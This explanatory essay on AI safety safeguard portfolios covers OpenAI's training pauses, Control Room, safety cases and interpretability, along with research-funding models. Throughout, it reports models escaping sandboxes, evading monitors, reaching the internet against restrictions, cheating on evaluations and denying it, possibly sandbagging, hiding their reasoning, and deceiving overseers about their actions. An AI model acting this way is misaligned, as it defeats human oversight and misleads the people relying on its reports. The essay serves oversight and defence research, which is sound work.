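OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), many other Astra jobs remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

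Pausing a model stops it from causing further harm, but only during the pause, which can also interrupt safety research. OpenAI therefore prioritized safety and alignment work when moving jobs to the new environments.

In September, a research model found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months and resumed on 1 October with the models offline. This time, a monitor had caught the model during training. Defence in depth should work this way, with one layer detecting the failure of another.

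In November, OpenAI described how four layers of protection apply at three stages. The layers are alignment, sandboxing, monitoring and blocking safeguards, which stop dangerous requests or actions. The table shows how their roles change from stage to stage.

| Layer | Research | Internal use by staff | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | too uncertain to rely on | carries more weight | carries the most weight, with blocking safeguards |
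| Sandboxing | carries the most weight, with monitoring | carries less weight, as the model needs more access | carries less weight |
| Blocking safeguards | often off for tests of ability | carry more weight | carry the most weight, with alignment |
| Monitoring | carries much of the weight | covers all use with tools | covers most use |

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it also wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

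This arrangement covers the setting that was missing in July, because a model that OpenAI never plans to release now has its own protections. But it also relies more on evidence of alignment as the model gains access to more systems. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could appear better aligned than it is, which could lead the company to loosen the sandbox when alignment is weak. Blocking safeguards and monitoring would then have to make up for both the weak alignment and the looser sandbox.

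OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes pushed ahead without asking for permission. It was not one of the models involved in the September pause. The case shows that OpenAI's review can stop a release after a poor result, though a model that concealed the same faults might have passed.

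OpenAI built a central system called Control Room to stop research jobs quickly. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces output. Output ends within 35 seconds after somebody orders a stop. The monitor that watches a model during training can also order one.

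When an alert needs a human decision, most of the delay comes before the stop. OpenAI's August targets allowed 30 minutes to notify staff, who then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The whole process could take about an hour, even with a 35-second stop. An hour would have been enough in July, when the agents were online for about three days before the break-in, but it could be too long for a faster attack.

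Many safeguards depend on Control Room, but OpenAI has designed it so that if it fails, it blocks every request to the models until it recovers. This already applies to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest. A failure would halt research, so people would notice it quickly. Anthropic's flag instead left the models running without protection or a record. The remaining danger is a model that runs outside Control Room, and OpenAI continually checks for this.

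OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously attack the research environment by trying to escape their sandboxes, reach the internet and contact agents that the company has isolated from them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to do all three, despite the stronger defences. The July agents had done the same, but this time OpenAI was looking for the weaknesses and could fix them before an unsupervised agent used them.

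Such tests can show whether containment holds against today's models, but a more capable successor might find an escape route that these models missed. A model used as a tester could also leave an escape route undiscovered by deliberately holding back, and running more copies of it would not help if they all held back too. Human testers or a model from another company could provide a more independent check.

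## Changing the mix as models and research change

Safeguards that contain today's models may not contain the next ones, so a developer has to keep revising its portfolio. It has to decide which safeguards to run now, based on how well they work on current models and what they cost, and separately which research to fund for later, based on what might be ready in time. A detector that misses 40% of dangerous cases may not be worth running now, especially if it raises many false alarms, but improving it could still be the best use of a research budget.

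### Spreading research across assumptions and time

Research on the safety of advanced AI is speculative because nobody knows what designs or objectives future systems will have. Krakovna (2017) argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that different teams should therefore start from different assumptions. This makes it more likely that at least one team is right, though some of the work may turn out to be useless.

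Suppose five teams each have a 20% chance of being right. If their chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one team is right. If they all depend on the same assumption and are right or wrong together, that chance is still 20%, so funding more teams helps only if they differ. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described its early research directions as a hedge in case some problems proved unsolvable, and hoped that ideas from one problem would help with others.

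Funders also have to divide effort between risks that may arrive soon and risks that may arrive later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that, other things being equal, people should work earlier and prefer risks that might come early, because the timing is uncertain, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these risks in future.

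Suppose doubling the number of researchers working on a risk halves it. An eleventh researcher then removes 9% of the remaining risk, but a 101st removes only 1%. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the risk arrives when the field has ten researchers and an 80% chance it arrives when the field has 100. The expected reduction in risk from adding one researcher is then 1.8% for the early case and 0.8% for the late case, so the early case deserves more effort even though it is much less likely.

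Early work may be aimed at systems nobody ends up building, which is the main reason for caution, but waiting is also becoming riskier. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi cites a METR estimate that AI has made AI research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. If the whole field sped up by 1.9 times, a capability expected in three years would arrive in about 19 months. Safety research would have to speed up as much to be ready.

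### A rule for comparing research programmes

A simple way to compare two programmes is to calculate

expected gain = chance of success in time × fall in joint miss rate

Suppose the current safeguards together miss 5% of dangerous cases. Programme A would improve one of their classifiers. Programme B would build a weak detector that misses 40% of dangerous cases. Its misses would be independent of those of the current safeguards, so the combined system would miss 40% of 5%, or 2%.

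| Programme | Chance of success in time | Joint miss rate if it succeeds | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: improve an existing classifier | 80% | 4.5% | 0.4 points |
| B: build an independent detector | 30% | 2% | 0.9 points |

Programme B is the better choice even though it will probably fail. It remains better as long as its chance of success is above about 13%.

The independence assumption may be wrong. The new detector catches 60% of dangerous cases overall, but it may catch fewer of those that get past the present stack. Programme B is the better choice only if its detector would catch at least 27% of those cases. A funder could test an early prototype on them before paying for the whole programme.

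Cost can also change the order. If B costs three times as much as A, its gain per unit of money is 0.3 points, compared with 0.4 for A. Funding both should gain about 1.2 points in total, slightly less than the sum of their separate gains, because the improved classifier would leave the new detector fewer cases to catch.

The starting figure should be the miss rate expected when the programme finishes. If newer models have made the old classifier ineffective by then, A could meet its goals and still add almost nothing. The rule also covers only one scenario at a time. To compare programmes for different scenarios, a funder has to multiply each programme's gain by the expected loss from its scenario.

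### Capability tests near their limits

Evidence from late 2026 gives several reasons to update a coverage matrix, starting with capability evaluations. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, already meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi points out that OpenAI has no higher level to test for.

Biology tests still show progress, but it is unclear what result would lead to action. In one Anthropic exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided the new model had not crossed its next biology threshold. thezvi agrees but asks what higher number would have changed that decision.

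Scores can also be too high or too low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. When AISI asked the models about the cheating, they admitted it less than half the time.

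A model that deliberately underperforms on tests would look less capable than it is. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in biology. Some of OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline there, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. The suspicion is a guess, since two sets of tests can disagree for ordinary reasons.

In the invented company's matrix, capability evaluations should keep the entry "informs a decision" only where an if-then commitment specifies which result would change the company's plans. If no score would change those plans, the entry should be "nothing".

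### Weaker monitoring and more evaluation awareness

In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could deteriorate. AISI then tracked the properties that make models easy to monitor. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

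The table shows two of the results, as given in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | about 6 minutes | about 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempted sandbox escapes that succeeded without an alarm | under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

The first result matters because a monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

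The second result is less alarming than it looks. AISI asked the models to try to escape from its least protected simulated sandbox, and it tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, and it caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated ones. The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. But refusal is a separate safeguard, and a misaligned model might not refuse.

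AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The invented company should therefore use separate rows for monitors that read only actions and monitors that also read reasoning, and should separate simple escapes from complicated ones. An actions-only monitor would be rated "detects" for complicated escapes but much lower for simple ones.

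Evaluation awareness has also increased. In one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts, signs inside the model suggested that recognising a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 96% and 43% figures measure different things, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and then behave as usual.

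cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't report how this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. The answer affects which cell to change. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in their tests. If better training is the reason, alignment training deserves more credit. If the newer models merely recognised the tests, alignment evaluations deserve less.

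A model that recognises a test may look better or worse than it is. In OpenAI research, models more inclined to second-guess their tests obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. OpenAI now combines fixed tests, observation of real use and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Their weaknesses differ somewhat. Fixed tests cover only known problems, while the agents find problems but don't show how common they are.

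### What readable neurons would change

Interpretability may have become more promising. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that many researchers were largely wrong to believe that most neurons, the small units whose activity makes up a model's calculations, mix unrelated concepts.

One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in an old image model that responded to both animals' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes, though researchers had treated it as a random mixture. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

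In Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, an estimated 90% or so of neurons have one job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a separate study by Anthropic researchers, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

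thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. The models differ, as do the tools and the standard for calling a neuron readable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers that standard too loose and doesn't think the work changes the big picture.

Nanda also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because neurons that look harmless separately could together be part of a dangerous plan. If a plan depended on 20 neurons, and an auditor had an independent 90% chance of understanding each, the auditor would understand all 20 only 12% of the time. Understanding some of them might still be enough to raise suspicion.

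Interpretability audits should keep the entry "informs a decision" for the internal agent in the invented company's matrix. The entry should change to "detects" only if the audits find misbehaviour that researchers have planted in a current model, preferably in cases that the monitors miss. The new results matter more for choosing research. If a funder had estimated that a programme on neuron-level audits had a 10% chance of succeeding in time and now estimates 20%, the programme's expected gain doubles, even though today's safeguards are no better.

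### Automating safety research

AI agents already do much of the research at leading AI companies. According to a letter that AISI's leaders sent to the British prime minister on 30 November, reported by Inc. Russia (2026), Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed nearly six working days' worth of agent work every day. Much of this comes from the companies' own estimates.

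AI agents should do best on safety research problems that researchers already know how to measure, because the agents can try a method, check the score and try again many times. Programme A addresses such a problem. Programme B requires someone to decide which cases the current safeguards miss, what a different detector might look for, and whether an apparent success is real.

Some evidence suggests that models are weaker at judging which ideas matter. In its biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but that it overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details were important (quoted by thezvi).

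That exercise didn't test how well models choose between safety proposals, but choosing between them requires similar judgement. AISI's letter also says that models can't interpret ambiguous results on their own, which could slow progress.

Cheap automated research could therefore shift effort towards what is easy to measure. Suppose A and B used to cost the same, but agents cut the cost of A to a tenth while B still needs people and costs as much as before. A now gives more than four times as much expected gain as B for the same money. That is a good reason to do A, but not to keep repeating it. If each further improvement to the classifier brings half the gain of the one before, the total can never exceed 0.8 points, less than the 0.9 expected from B alone.

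Agents could also have the opposite effect by taking over the well-measured problems and leaving human researchers more time for the rest. The outcome will depend on how companies use that time, and the paper counts from 2024 and 2025 are too old to show it.

If agents produce more research than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check it. AISI warns that cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, and gives safety research as an example. An agent could report a new detector that works only on the test cases. Funders should therefore reserve some human time for choosing problems and designing tests the agents haven't seen.

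### When to review the portfolio

A yearly review would be too slow for changes like these, so a developer also needs to review the mix after certain events. The main ones are a new model, a new setting, an incident, and evidence that a measure has failed, even if no harm has followed.

| Trigger | Example from 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model | OpenAI found on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools |
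| New setting | a model moves from OpenAI's research environment to its staff | a safety review comes first |
| Incident | agents in an AISI hacking test acted against real people | AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests |
| Failure of a measure | METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents at OpenAI to avoid monitoring | OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards |

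AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October. It had first tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes. A developer should leave the cell at its lower value until somebody has tested the repair.

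Companies need a way to decide when a model is new enough to require a review. OpenAI has proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability. The first level would focus on monitorability. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering a review, unless other tests detect the change.

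A safety case can show which reasoning such triggers affect. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so staff need to recheck the argument if the context changes. A good safety case also lists its assumptions, so staff can see which ones a new discovery has undermined.

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training on 28 September. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process:

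1. The team writes a safety case before it starts or continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. The case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
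4. During training, the run stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, a prepared plan pauses every related run.

The last step protects against common-cause failure, because several runs may depend on the same assumption. OpenAI had faced this situation eight days earlier, when a research model reached an outside chatbot. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the safety case for that run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and it applied to other runs too, so the September pause covered all of OpenAI's most capable models, not just the one used in that run.

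The guidelines also call for limits on how often models may recognise tests before a run is blocked, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such a limit would be difficult to set. If a model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of runs, a strict limit would stop nearly everything. A limit that counts only what models write could favour models that recognise tests without mentioning it. It would be more useful to measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

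The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so the later stages need their own safety cases. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. thezvi likes the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. thezvi would also treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would make reviews more frequent, but it would warn the developer before a second safeguard was needed.

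### Specialising or keeping alternatives alive

Reviews will sometimes suggest dropping a method, and there are good reasons to concentrate on the best current ones. Every extra safeguard needs staff, computing and a new round of tests for each model, and people who work on one method for years tend to get better at it. A weak alternative that fails in the same cases as a stronger method isn't worth the upkeep.

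But rankings can change quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how hopes for interpretability rose in 2023 and collapsed over the next two years. Methods that had worked on tiny models failed on real ones, and for tasks such as lie detection they generally did no better than simpler techniques. A funder who judged the field by its results in 2025 could easily have abandoned it a year before Cammarata's essay.

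A simple method can become valuable when a developer needs a check that uses little enough compute to run all the time. The same account describes linear probes, which look for a single direction in a model's internal activity, as the crudest technique in the field, but classifiers that read internal activity are now the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring. Help Net Security reports that these classifiers check every piece of text a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators.

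Maintaining a second monitoring method insures a company against the failure of its best one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the best monitor stops working because models no longer write revealing reasoning. Getting a replacement working would take 24 months if the company has dropped every alternative, but three months if a small team has kept a second method up to date. Maintaining the second method therefore cuts the expected time without a working monitor from 7.2 months to 0.9. This benefit disappears if the second method also relies on written reasoning, and it shrinks if the team has tested that method only on old models.

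The best balance also depends on who is choosing. A developer with a model to release next month should run the safeguards that work best together now, and can specialise in a few of them. Krakovna's argument applies more to a whole field, where one team's failure does less damage if other teams started from different assumptions. Companies have commercial reasons to favour research that also improves their products, so public and philanthropic funders are better placed to support the less popular alternatives. These funders could ask each programme to show every year, on a current model, that its method still catches some dangerous cases the leading methods miss.
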